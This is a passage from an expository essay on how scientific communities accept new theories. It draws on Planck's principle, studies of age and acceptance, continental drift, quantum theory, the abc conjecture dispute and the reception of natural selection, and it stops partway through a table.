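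In *Beetles*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2017) model how this can happen. Tenured scientists decide who else gets tenure, and they somewhat favour candidates who share their beliefs. With enough favouritism, a false belief can survive indefinitely, however many of its believers retire. Planck assumed that the next generation would grow up with the new idea, and the model, though theoretical, shows why it might not.

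### The dispute behind Planck's remark

Planck drew his conclusion from an early argument about the second law of thermodynamics. In his doctoral thesis of 1879, he treated the flow of heat from a hot body to a cold one as irreversible. His opponents included the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, a leader of the energetics school, which compared this flow to a falling weight. The comparison fails because a pendulum's weight swings back up after it falls, but heat does not return to the hotter body by itself.

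The sociologist Peter Messeri checked Planck's story in *Age Differences in the Reception of New Scientific Theories* (1988). The community as a whole accepted Planck's view before its opponents had died. Planck gave few dates, but not much more than ten years seem to have passed between his first failed attempts to gain recognition and what he called universal acceptance, and Ostwald lived until 1932. The two sides also didn't divide by generation. Ostwald was only five years older than Planck, while Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work on entropy did much to win the argument, was fourteen years older. Planck did have some reason to complain about his elders, since he recalled that Gustav Kirchhoff, one of Germany's leading physicists, had read his thesis and disapproved of it.

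Elsewhere, Planck said only that conversion is rare: "it rarely happens that Saul becomes Paul" (quoted in Diamond, 1980, *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*). His own career doesn't fit this version very well either. According to the historian Bernard Cohen, Planck convinced most of his peers of his revolutionary ideas, not only the young (cited in Mercier, 2014, *Planck's Cynical View Of Scientific Change*).

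Mercier thinks that scientists adopt new theories quickly when the evidence is good. Isaac Newton's theory of light, for example, overturned centuries-old beliefs, yet a short article with few experiments persuaded many readers before Newton had any authority. Mercier's claim seems broadly right, but it is hard to test with famous successes, because we know afterwards which theories deserved support, and good theories that scientists never accepted do not appear in the histories.

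### How much difference does age make?

If Planck was right, older scientists should accept new theories later than younger ones, or not at all. Antoine Lavoisier and Charles Darwin both expected this. Lavoisier wrote that the mind "gets creased into a way of seeing things" and noted with satisfaction that young people were taking up chemistry without believing in phlogiston. Darwin looked to "young and rising naturalists" to judge his theory fairly.

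In 1978 the philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Darwin's expectation on 67 British scientists. The blog Nintil gives their main figures in a review of research on age and science. Within ten years after *On the Origin of Species* was published in 1859, 50 of the 67 had accepted evolution, though not necessarily natural selection. The 50 had an average age of 39.6, compared with 48.1 for the 17 who had not accepted it. Among the 50, age made no difference to how soon they accepted evolution.

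Hull and his colleagues followed individual scientists, so their study is better evidence of conversion than the turnover calculation. Three-quarters of these scientists came to accept evolution within a decade, although some of the youngest may have had no firm view to give up.

Age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance. This makes age a poor guide to what a particular scientist will think, but the old and the young may still differ noticeably as groups. In a field that is half young and half old, for example, 85 per cent of the young and 60 per cent of the old might accept a theory. Age would then explain only about 8 per cent of the variation, even though the old would be more than twice as likely as the young to reject the theory.

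Diamond found a similar result for cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study economic history. He classified 117 people as cliometricians or not and compared their years of birth. Older people were less likely to have adopted the method, but year of birth again explained less than 10 per cent of the variation. Adoption is an imperfect measure of belief, since an older historian could think cliometrics sound and still not want to retrain.

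Gilman McCann's *Chemistry Transformed* (1978) examines Lavoisier's case through scientific papers written between 1760 and 1795. Overall, younger authors were more likely to use the oxygen theory. But the first converts, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. The young took the lead only after 1785, when the whole community was changing its mind.

McCann also compared France, where the average age of scientists was falling, with Britain, where it was rising. He argued that the ageing of the British community slowed acceptance among British scientists of every age. If so, comparisons of individuals will miss some of the effect of age, because a young chemist may respond differently when his colleagues are older than when they are his own age. But Britain and France differed in many other ways, and two countries are too few to separate the causes.

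The largest study in Nintil's review, by the historian Frank Sulloway in the *Handbook of Genius*, found a clearer effect of age. It covered almost four thousand scientists and 28 controversies between 1543 and the 1960s. Scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely to support an innovation, but the effect varied widely between controversies. For Freud's psychoanalysis, the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.50, so age explained about a quarter of the variation. In a nineteenth-century dispute over whether life can arise from non-living matter, there was no reliable correlation.

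Sulloway's average therefore gives Planck some support, but we can't use it to predict how the next controversy will go. Historians may also be more likely to remember a dispute as a major controversy if it divided the generations.

Diamond found that younger scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. This is some evidence against the idea that young scientists accept more new theories simply because they are less critical.

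### Why the first converts to moving continents were older

Messeri studied 96 North American earth scientists active in the 1960s and early 1970s. He read their publications to find the year each began working on the assumption that the crust moves sideways. He measured their career age, meaning how long they had been working scientists, and took account of their research interests and professional eminence.

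The early adopters were much older. Scientists who adopted the new framework by 1963 had a career age 19 years higher, on average, than those who had not, and the gap was 23 years for those who adopted it in 1964. Once opinion began to turn in 1966, the gap narrowed and then reversed, so the later adopters were younger than the remaining holdouts.

Messeri explained this by professional risk. When most of a field considers a theory disreputable, a scientist who adopts it may lose reputation, funding or a job. An established professor can withstand these losses better than someone looking for a first post, so the few early supporters tend to be senior. Once the theory becomes respectable, the risk disappears, and younger scientists change faster because they have less invested in the old framework. The chemists McCann studied followed the same order.

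Some people in the geological story fit this account. Harry Hess and Tuzo Wilson were in their fifties when they did their main work on the moving sea floor, while Xavier Le Pichon was still in his twenties when he completed a thesis rejecting it. Fred Vine was a graduate student when he explained the magnetic stripes, but he worked in Britain, where the risk was presumably lower.

The explanation is plausible, but Messeri's data do not prove it. Early adopters were few, and older scientists might have adopted the theory first for other reasons, such as a broader knowledge of the evidence. He also measured what people published, which is a better guide to whether they used the theory in their work than to whether they believed it. A junior scientist who privately believed in moving continents but wrote nothing about them would count as a non-adopter. We therefore cannot tell from his figures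 whether young Americans doubted the theory before 1966 or merely kept quiet about it.

In *How does a new theory come to be accepted?*, the philosopher Brad Wray (2011) used evidence of this kind to argue that Thomas Kuhn was mistaken in suggesting that new frameworks usually come from young scientists and that older scientists are slow to accept them. Wray used the revolution in geology to study how a new theory replaces an old one.

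*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) reports Wray's finding that middle-aged scientists made a disproportionate share of significant discoveries. One of his cases was bacteriology between 1877 and 1898. The oldest scientists, however, contributed the least. The young founders of quantum mechanics, such as Werner Heisenberg and Paul Dirac, seem to have been exceptions. Nintil suggests that the collapse of an old theory may favour the young because experience with it is suddenly worth less.

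Kuhn wrote that the inventors of a new framework are almost always either very young or very new to the field. This is a little broader than the usual summary of his claim. Evidence about age bears only on the first possibility.

### What happened when eminent scientists died

Economists have tested a different version of Planck's claim by studying scientists' deaths. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, began with 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5 per cent of the profession. They identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61.

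Azoulay and his colleagues defined these scientists' fields starting from the papers each had led in the last five years of life. They used software from PubMed, an index of biomedical research, to find other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. They counted each group of related papers as a subfield, which gave 3,076 very narrow subfields. For comparison, they built another 31,142 around similar papers by 5,809 eminent scientists who were still alive. They matched the papers on journal, year, number of authors and citations, and the scientists on age. Activity in the two sets had followed the same course before the deaths, so any difference afterwards was probably caused by the deaths.

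After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers. In a subfield that would otherwise have published 100 papers, they would write about 9 instead of 11, while other scientists would write about 97 instead of 89. The total number of papers rose by an estimated 5 per cent or so, which was not clearly distinguishable from no change. The two groups diverged further over the following years, and Azoulay and colleagues found the same pattern in research grants.

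The additional papers were unusually influential. The number of papers by non-collaborators rose by about 38 per cent among the most-cited 1 per cent, but did not rise among the least-cited quarter. The additional papers addressed the subfield's main questions, but they tended to cite recent work from elsewhere and nothing from within the subfield. Most came from scientists who had published little or nothing there before. These scientists were not usually beginners, so they fit Kuhn's description of people who are new to a field better than his description of the young.

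Azoulay and his colleagues think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars were in a position to keep rivals out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications, and three edited journals. The rise in papers by non-collaborators was larger for more eminent stars, at about 13 per cent for those with above-average citations and about 4 per cent for the others. The researchers also found signs that outsiders were less likely to enter if the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, although they caution that these comparisons show only correlations.

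These results show who works in a field, but very little about who changes their mind. Azoulay and his colleagues counted papers and grants, and did not ask whether any scientist had accepted or rejected a theory. A newcomer could apply a new method to the star's favourite question while agreeing with everything the star believed. The former collaborators' output may have fallen because they had lost a colleague, and perhaps a laboratory or a source of ideas, rather than because they had lost an argument.

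The paper is also about ordinary research, because molecular biology has had a settled framework for decades. Azoulay and his colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies gave little support to the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. In their own study, they found no sign that the newcomers overturned what the subfield already believed. The newcomers did not write more papers in total, because they moved their effort from other topics. The results therefore "lend credence" only to a modified version of Planck's remark, in which an eminent person's presence affects what others choose to study.

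Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young, and it was small and uncertain for those who died at an advanced age. If change depended on an old guard dying off, the deaths of the oldest stars should have made the most difference. The oldest may already have lost much of their influence.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

In a much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, Cui and colleagues analysed the work of more than 12 million scientists from 1960 to 2020. They found that scientists produce more work that connects existing ideas and less that disrupts a field as they age, according to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026). Cui and colleagues wrote that even Einstein turned from disruptor to gatekeeper when quantum mechanics challenged his view of the universe.

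The result depends on what "disrupt" means. Cui and colleagues looked at later papers and counted three kinds: those that cite a given paper but none of its references (i), those that cite both (j), and those that cite only the references (k). The disruption index is then

D = (i − j)/(i + j + k).

A paper can score high without replacing the work it built on, even though that is what a high score is supposed to mean. For example, a paper cited by only three later papers, two of the first kind and one of the second, scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

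In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026), Larrègue and Gingras used the study's own data to rank countries by the share of their papers with positive disruption scores. Iraq came first with 57.5 per cent and Nigeria second with 56 per cent. China had only 26.9 per cent, although the average career age of its scientists was almost the same. They suggest that the index may reflect local citation habits. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a reanalysis of the link with age. Disruption scores do fall as scientists get older, but they may mostly measure something other than the ability to found a new line of research.

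Given these objections, this evidence seems too weak to support the claim that older scientists make fewer revolutions. The objections also weaken one part of the star-scientist study by Azoulay and his colleagues, which relied partly on an earlier version of the same index to conclude that newcomers had not overturned their subfields.

Cui and colleagues also argued that the end of mandatory retirement in the United States in 1994 had slowed the renewal of ideas. Their evidence was that American papers began to cite older work than British ones. Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was only about 0.3 years and statistically significant in just two years, 1998 and 1999. The average age of references has also been rising for about a century. Moreover, citing an old paper doesn't mean that a scientist has rejected a new theory.

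A 2015 study by Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya, summarized by Nintil, gives better evidence that young researchers try more new ideas. They searched biomedical papers published since 1946 for words and phrases that had recently entered the literature. Young researchers used new ideas more often, but teams that combined a young researcher with an experienced one used them most. The study measured whether researchers used new ideas in their work, and age may affect this more than it affects whether they accept those ideas. Kuhn's middle-aged physicists, who believed in relativity but never felt at home in it, would be an example of this difference.

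*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that senior scientists were less willing to adopt research ideas proposed by an AI system, and that senior social scientists accounted for much of the apparent resistance in the social sciences. Scientists generally preferred ideas that resembled their own work. But choosing a project is a much smaller step than changing a framework, and senior scientists may decline ideas because they already have enough of their own.

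*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), which examines the rise of deep learning, argues that the position and influence of established scientists often matter more than their age. This fits the star-scientist results and helps explain why studies of age disagree, since older scientists tend to have more influence, but not always.

### Lifelong holdouts

Some eminent scientists never changed their minds. Joseph Priestley, who had isolated the gas that Lavoisier named oxygen, published another defence of phlogiston in 1800, four years before he died. The Harvard zoologist Louis Agassiz opposed evolution until his death in 1873. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys still rejected the idea that continents move when he died in 1989 at 97.

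None of the three was simply hostile to new ideas. As a young man, Agassiz had championed the theory that ice once covered much of northern Europe, which many geologists found hard to believe. Jeffreys had a good objection to Wegener's version of continental drift, but he continued to reject drift after Hess had answered that objection.

Their colleagues accepted the new theories without waiting for them. Most chemists had abandoned phlogiston before Priestley died, and many of Agassiz's own students became evolutionists. Geologists had been teaching plate tectonics for about twenty years when Jeffreys died. Messeri reviewed the history and concluded that an ageing elite has very rarely delayed a whole community's acceptance of a new idea. Planck's principle looks truer than it is because people remember the last defenders of an old theory, who are usually elderly, while younger opponents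 have had time to change their minds.

Influential opponents may have more effect while a new theory is still in its waiting phase. Hess's caution about sea-floor spreading may be one example. If even a Princeton professor in his fifties felt pressure from senior colleagues, some younger scientists probably never published such ideas. Studies that count converts to a successful theory would miss these scientists.

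## What made acceptance fast or slow?

The table compares the three main episodes. Quantum theory has two rows because physicists accepted the light quantum slowly and quantum mechanics quickly.

| Framework | Waiting phase | Spreading phase | What ended the wait | What stayed in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Euclidean geometry | 37 years (1829–1866) | 14 to 25 years | Gauss's letters and new translations, followed by Beltrami's disc | Whether it could describe physical space |
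| Moving continents | About 45 years in Britain, 54 in the United States (from 1912) | Less than ten years in Britain, about four in the United States | Rock magnetism in Britain, magnetic stripes and earthquakes in the United States | What drives the plates, and how far back the theory applies |
| Light quantum | About 15 years (from 1905) | About ten years | Several results, with Compton's arriving after opinion had begun to shift | How light can behave as both wave and particle |
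| Quantum mechanics | Months (1925–26) | Two or three years | Schrödinger's equation and Born's probabilities | What the theory describes |

The waiting phases range from a few months to 54 years, but the spreading phases range only from about two years to 25. The main thing to explain is therefore why some waits were so long.

### Testing the candidate causes

A successful prediction seems to persuade opponents only when their own framework cannot account for the result. Prediction had the greatest effect in American geology, where matching magnetic stripes, which believers in fixed continents could not explain, converted sceptics within weeks. Robert Millikan, however, could confirm Einstein's equation and still reject light quanta, because he could hope that someone would derive the equation from waves. Geometry had no comparable prediction, because no measurement of the time could distinguish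 Lobachevsky's space from Euclid's.

A model in familiar terms helped when experts could not see how a new idea made sense, as Beltrami's disc did for non-Euclidean geometry and Schrödinger's equation did for the atom. Arthur Holmes explained continental drift by convection, which physicists already understood, but American geologists remained hostile. They had always been able to follow Wegener's claim but thought it was false.

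New problems to solve seem to have affected how fast a framework spread more than how long it took to start spreading. Physicists could apply quantum mechanics to one atom or molecule after another. Plate tectonics gave geophysicists similar work, and Dan McKenzie thought the important step was recognizing that plates are rigid. Rigidity let researchers calculate the plates' movements without knowing what force caused them. The evidence for rigidity was clear on the ocean floor but not on land, so in McKenzie's view nobody could have proposed the theory fifty years earlier. By contrast, Poincaré's applications of non-Euclidean geometry came in the 1880s, after many mathematicians had already accepted it.

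Conflict with prior commitments delayed three of the four frameworks, but the size of the conflict does not predict the length of the delay. Quantum mechanics required physicists to give up strict causality, arguably a bigger change than giving up fixed continents, but it was accepted the fastest of the four. By 1925 physicists knew that their old theory of the atom was failing. Euclid's geometry had no such failures in 1829, and American geologists in the 1920s had a model of the crust that made excellent predictions.

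Strong evidence can also overcome a conflict with an accepted view. The philosopher Rachel Laudan pointed out that continental drift contradicted the accepted view of a solid Earth, but so did isostasy, the principle that the crust floats. Geologists accepted isostasy because the evidence was overwhelming. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reviews this debate, including her argument and McKenzie's.

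Institutions mattered too. Physicists in the 1920s had fast journals and frequent visitors, which Lobachevsky lacked in Kazan, and the US Navy paid for most of the ocean surveys. The sociologist John Stewart compared individual geologists' stated attitudes to continental drift up to the 1950s to look for social influences. He found that geologists who had published more were more hostile to the idea, while those who knew southern-hemisphere rocks or had trained outside the earth sciences were more favourable.

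Stewart thought that productive geologists had invested more in the orthodox view. They may also have known more of the objections to the new one, and Stewart conceded that his figures could be interpreted in several ways. His result is hard to reconcile with Peter Messeri's finding that the first Americans to adopt the new framework in the 1960s already had long careers, although the two studies cover different periods and measure different things.

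Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five causes. The condition of the old framework seems to best explain the differences in waiting time, because the only short wait came when experts already wanted a replacement. But acceptance does not require a crisis, since mathematicians accepted non-Euclidean geometry without ever losing confidence in Euclid's.

### Rival explanations of theory choice

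Philosophers have tried to explain more generally why scientists prefer one theory to another. Imre Lakatos described science as a competition between research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of assumptions that its scientists will not give up, and auxiliary hypotheses that they change when predictions fail. A programme progresses if those changes lead to new predictions that succeed, and degenerates if they only account for the failed ones.

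The historian Henry Frankel applied Lakatos's idea of research programmes to geology and found three, based on a contracting Earth, permanent continents and oceans, and drift. Supporters of drift won when their prediction of symmetrical magnetic stripes succeeded. But they had kept changing their account of what moved the continents. Frankel counted that account as part of the programme's hard core, so he concluded that Lakatos was wrong to treat the core as fixed.

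Larry Laudan dropped the idea of a fixed core and compared theories by the problems they solved. On his account, an unsolved problem counts heavily against a theory only if a rival has solved it. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another and Lavoisier's chemistry did not, so the resemblance was an anomaly for Lavoisier, but his theory solved more problems elsewhere. The weakness of Laudan's account is that there is no agreed way to count problems or weigh a large one against several small ones.

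In 1989 the two Laudans suggested that scientists also differ in how strict their standards are. Some accept a theory early on modest evidence, and everyone agrees once it meets the strictest standard, which the Laudans took to be a successful new prediction. This fits the order in which geologists accepted continental drift fairly well. Matching rocks convinced many geologists in the southern hemisphere, magnetism convinced the British, and the Americans waited for the magnetic stripes on the seafloor. The philosopher Matthias Kaiser objected that scientists with identical standards can still disagree, because they interpret the data through different theories.

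Paul Thagard explained theory choice in terms of explanatory coherence, or how well a set of beliefs fits together. His computer program ECHO treats each hypothesis and observation as a point in a network. Two points raise each other's value if one helps explain the other, and lower it if they conflict. Observations also get some support of their own. The program adjusts the values repeatedly until they settle, and the theory that explains more with fewer assumptions usually ends up with higher values.

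The program reproduces how whole groups of beliefs change together. But its user must first decide what explains what, and opponents often disagree about that. For example, a believer in land bridges would have entered them as a good explanation of the shared fossils, but Wegener would not have.

Scholars who emphasise social causes go further and deny that the evidence alone settled the matter. Stewart argued that even the *Eltanin* profile was open to doubt. Neil Opdyke recalled that his colleague James Heirtzler at first called it too perfect and attributed it to electrical currents in the mantle. An expanding Earth, which Bruce Heezen favoured, would also have produced symmetrical stripes. The historian Homer LeGrand thought that Heezen's side lost partly because its few members lacked authority and were inactive in the crucial years. That may explain why they lost so quickly, but geologists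 also had a good reason to prefer plate tectonics, because earthquakes at the ocean trenches showed that plates converge there.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that bias had helped geologists agree on continental drift. They gave extra weight to their own specialities and findings, and they followed influential colleagues. Solomon thought they would have taken much longer to agree if each had weighed all the evidence rationally. But similar biases had presumably helped to keep American geologists hostile to drift for forty years. Her account needs to explain why biases that hindered acceptance in 1926 sped it up in 1966.

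### A Bayesian example

Bayesian accounts treat a belief as a probability that changes with the evidence according to a fixed rule. The rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 1 per cent, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 99. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result on the new theory ÷ its probability on the old theory).

Suppose researchers obtain three independent results, each ten times as likely if the new theory is true as if it is false. A sceptic starts by giving the theory a 1 per cent chance, and a sympathiser gives it 10 per cent. The first result raises the sceptic's odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of 10/109, or about 9 per cent.

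| Results so far | Sceptic | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 10% |
| One | 9% | 53% |
| Two | 50% | 92% |
| Three | 91% | 99.1% |

The first result widens the gap between them from 9 percentage points to 43, but by the third it has narrowed to 8. Sceptics can therefore look stubborn for years and then change their minds together, even though they have followed the same rule as everyone else. Something similar may have happened in geology, where the British and the Americans disagreed widely in 1964 but nearly agreed a few years later.

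The example also suggests why most geologists did not accept continental drift until 1966, even though, as the philosopher Richard Nunan found, some of the evidence from the 1950s was already hard to explain on rival theories. A sceptic whose confidence in drift rose from 1 to 9 per cent would still have called himself a sceptic.

The factor of ten assumes that the method behind each result is sound. McKenzie thought geologists had been right to distrust rock magnetism, because it relied on a long chain of reasoning and such chains are rarely correct in the earth sciences. If an argument has five steps and each is 80 per cent reliable, the chain holds only 33 per cent of the time. Suppose a sound chain would give the observed result 50 per cent of the time if the new theory is true and 5 per cent of the time if the old one is, while a faulty chain would give it 20 per cent of the time in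 either case. The result is then only about twice as likely if the new theory is true, and the sceptic's confidence in that theory rises from 1 to 2 per cent.

The rule does not supply the starting figures of 1 and 10 per cent, and scientists may disagree mostly about those. It describes how people come to accept a theory but not how they learn to use it. Most seriously, it cannot properly handle hypotheses nobody has thought of.

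A hypothetical physicist in 1916 gives light quanta a 1 per cent chance, the existing wave theory 49 per cent, and some better, undiscovered wave theory the other 50 per cent. If Millikan's result is ten times as likely under either light quanta or the undiscovered theory as under the existing theory, it raises his belief in light quanta only to 1.8 per cent. More results of the same kind can never raise it above 2 per cent, because they support the undiscovered theory equally.

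Nobody can calculate what an unknown theory would predict, so the 50 per cent is a guess. The philosopher Kyle Stanford calls such theories unconceived alternatives and argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the ones that later replaced their own. The same problem affects how scientists interpret single results. Xavier Le Pichon counted the low heat flow through the sea floor against Harry Hess's theory because he had not thought of seawater carrying the heat away.

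### Claims that scientists were right to resist

Every framework in the table succeeded, which is why historians study it. Suppose scientists meet 100 radical proposals, five of which are correct, and resist them all at first. They are right to resist 95 of them, but a reader who knows only the other five will conclude that resistance is always a mistake.

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new radiation, N-rays, which he detected by watching for a faint spark to brighten slightly. Many other scientists, mostly French, soon reported seeing the rays' effects. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and, in the dark, secretly removed the prism that supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum. The experimenters kept reporting the same spectrum.

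Polywater lasted longer. In the 1960s, Soviet chemists reported that water condensed in very thin quartz tubes was thicker than ordinary water and froze at a lower temperature. Chemists published hundreds of papers on it, and its main champion, Boris Deryagin, did not concede until 1973 that impurities were responsible.

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode. They said the apparatus gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. Fusing two heavy-hydrogen nuclei releases about 3.7 million electronvolts on average, and about half of these reactions emit a neutron. One watt of heat should therefore come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone in the room, but Fleischmann and Pons detected far fewer. Many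 laboratories failed to reproduce the heat, and by November a US Department of Energy panel had found no convincing evidence of fusion.

N-rays, polywater and cold fusion each attracted followers within weeks or a few years, so quick support is not evidence that an idea is right. Later work is a better guide. Closer checks made the evidence for all three disappear, while better instruments strengthened the case for continental drift.

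These were claims about particular effects, which laboratories could test directly. The expanding Earth is a closer parallel to continental drift, because it was a rival framework for the whole subject. According to Rachel Laudan, Tuzo Wilson worked on expansion, contraction and convection at the same time in the late 1950s and early 1960s, before he settled on the idea that led to plate tectonics. American geologists had accused Wegener of failing to consider several hypotheses in this way. Doing so let Wilson learn a theory's strengths without committing himself to it.

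### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

Resistance is much harder to judge while a dispute is still open. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers that claimed to prove the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory. It concerns whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 3 + 5 = 8, d is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which is larger than c, as it usually is. For 1 + 8 = 9, d is only 2 × 3 = 6. The conjecture is that for any positive number ε, however small, only finitely many such sums satisfy

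c > d^(1 + ε).

If ε is 0.1, then 1 + 8 = 9 is an exception, because d is 6 and 6^1.1 is about 7.2, which is less than 9. The sum 5 + 27 = 32 is not an exception, because d is 30 and 30^1.1 is about 42.

Mochizuki built a new framework for the proof, inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). He gives a simplified version of its central idea in a progress report, *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). Raising numbers to the power N preserves multiplication, since (xy)^N = x^N · y^N, but not addition. He takes two copies of a number system, joins them through this power map, and tries to reconstruct the addition in both copies from the structure they share.

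Taking the Nth power multiplies the logarithm of a number's size, called its height h, by N. Suppose one could show that the height nevertheless stays the same, apart from an error of at most C. Then

Nh ≤ h + C, so h ≤ C/(N − 1),

and the height cannot grow without limit. The real theory seeks a bound of this kind for the heights of certain curves, and the abc conjecture would follow from it.

The dispute is about how the third paper derives this inequality, Corollary 3.12, from Theorem 3.11. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German number theorists, discussed this step with Mochizuki in Kyoto in 2018 and concluded that the proof fails at that point. They argued that if one compares the copies consistently, the inequality no longer gives a useful bound. Mochizuki replied that they had merged copies that the theory must keep separate.

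The papers appeared in March 2021 in a journal of Mochizuki's own institute. Fesenko defends this choice in *About the Study of IUT and New IUT Prizes*, arguing that specially appointed editors made the decision and that 90 per cent of the experts in the relevant field, anabelian geometry, work in Japan. Few mathematicians elsewhere changed their minds. *ABC is Still a Conjecture*, a hostile blog post from that year, says that only a small circle in Kyoto and Nottingham believes the proof. Joshi (2025) argues in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Scholze and Stix are wrong but that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete. Joshi thinks Mochizuki never showed how to produce the many distinct copies that the proof needs.

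Two groups are now trying to write the theory in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. One is Project LANA, an international team based at ZEN University in Japan that began preparing in 2023. In July 2026 the team was still suspending judgment on whether Mochizuki had proved the conjecture, according to ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). Many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, and the team could not tell whether the proof has a gap or they had not understood the theory deeply enough.

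Mochizuki leads the other group. In April 2026 he said its work was early in the first of five stages, the one that covers the disputed step. He says the logic of that step is simple, and he values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it. He also describes a vicious circle in which mathematicians will not study the theory until they are confident it is correct, and cannot become confident without studying it.

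The mathematician O'Neil (2012) argued in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* that an argument counts as a proof only if it can readily convince other mathematicians, and that the person who claims the proof is responsible for convincing them. This is a sensible rule for deciding how busy people should spend their time, but it is a poor test of truth, since Lobachevsky's geometry was sound even though he wrote obscurely and convinced almost nobody.

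IUT has gone fourteen years without general acceptance, less than half of Lobachevsky's wait, so the delay alone is little evidence of an error. The quality of the criticism is more informative. Ostrogradsky admitted that he did not understand most of what Lobachevsky had written, whereas Scholze and Stix discussed the theory with Mochizuki and objected to a particular step. Eight years later, a team that had set out to verify the theory was stuck at the same step. A real gap in the proof is therefore the more likely explanation for the delay, although a checked Lean proof of the step would overturn this judgment. IUT still lacks a model like Beltrami's disc that would let doubters check it in familiar terms.

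### Evidence from thousands of new ideas

Researchers can partly avoid the bias towards famous successes by following many ideas from their first appearance. *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) used software to find nearly 60,000 new terms that entered the scientific literature between 1993 and 2016. The researchers traced these terms through the titles and abstracts of 38 million articles and examined which features in one year were associated with wider use in the next. The table shows how much use differed when each feature was one standard deviation higher and the others were held constant.

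| Feature of the idea | Difference in articles using it |
|---|---|
| Authors use it consistently with the same other terms | +53% |
| It belongs to an established research topic | +25% |
| It appears alongside prominent ideas | +15% |
| The authors who use it belong to one close-knit community | −15% |
| Abstracts that mention it are easy to read | +9% |
| Prominent authors use it | +5% |

The content of an idea and its connections with other ideas predicted its spread better than its authors' prominence did. These differences grew as ideas aged. Greater consistency was associated with one to three extra articles a year in an idea's first seven years, and with about 15 a year after two decades. Ideas that stayed within one community spread less, which is similar to the case of IUT, whose supporters are mostly in two cities.

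These are correlations, and a term may come to be used consistently because researchers have already adopted it. The study also measures use rather than acceptance, so an abstract that rejects cold fusion still counts as a use of the term. Very few of the 60,000 terms can have stood for a new framework, and a framework that replaces an established research tradition cannot easily benefit from belonging to it. Schrödinger's equation and Klein's geometry came closest to doing so because they used familiar mathematics.

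Other studies found that the source of an idea matters more. In one, reported by Scientific American, an idea's spread depended on the prestige of the institution where it began. *Marginalized and Overlooked?* (Cheng and Weinberg, 2025) found that biomedical researchers underuse important new ideas from female scientists, partly because women have fewer connections in research networks. The larger study found almost no difference by sex, but it controlled for several features of authors' networks, which may have removed some of the disadvantage that Cheng and Weinberg measured.

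## Why do misconceptions persist after a framework is accepted?

A community can agree on a word before it agrees on the concept behind it, as biologists did with evolution. Most of the British scientists in David Hull's study accepted evolution within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, but many biologists doubted natural selection, Darwin's main explanation of how evolution works, until the 1930s. Similarly, many students pass a physics course and still believe that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. This is a misconception, a belief that conflicts with an accepted framework the person has studied. Disagreements over what quantum mechanics means are not misconceptions in this sense, because physicists have no accepted answer.

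### Evolution without natural selection

Darwin claimed that living species descend, with changes, from earlier ones, and that natural selection causes most of the change. In natural selection, individuals differ at birth in ways unrelated to what they need, those with useful differences leave more offspring, and the useful differences become more common. People called both ideas "Darwinism". According to Larson's *The Reception of Darwinism in the Nineteenth Century* (2009), almost every biologist accepted common descent by 1880, but natural selection lost so much support that by 1900 biologists were speaking of its eclipse.

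The doubters had some good arguments. In 1866 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated from its rate of cooling that the Earth was about 100 million years old, which seemed too short a time for such a slow process. Physicists removed this objection only in the early twentieth century, when they took radioactive heat into account.

Inheritance was a harder problem. Darwin at first assumed that offspring blend their parents' traits. If a bird with a beak 8 mm longer than normal mates with a normal bird, and its descendants also mate with normal birds, blending gives its young beaks 4 mm longer than normal, its grandchildren 2 mm and its great-grandchildren 1 mm. After ten generations the difference is less than a hundredth of a millimetre, and selection has almost nothing left to favour.

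Genes do not blend, so the bird passes the whole variant to about half its young. If one copy gives the full 8 mm, and carriers leave 10 per cent more offspring than other birds, the number of carriers grows on average by 10 per cent per generation. One carrier becomes about 117 after fifty generations, although chance eliminates many new variants early.

Without a theory of this kind, many biologists turned to other explanations of evolution, or added them to natural selection. Larson describes four.

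| Alternative | Cause of change | Supporter or example |
|---|---|---|
| Theistic evolution | God supplies useful variations, or built a direction into the laws of development | The Harvard botanist Asa Gray |
| Lamarckism | Organisms pass on traits that they gained through use or lost through disuse | Darwin, who gave it a growing role in later editions |
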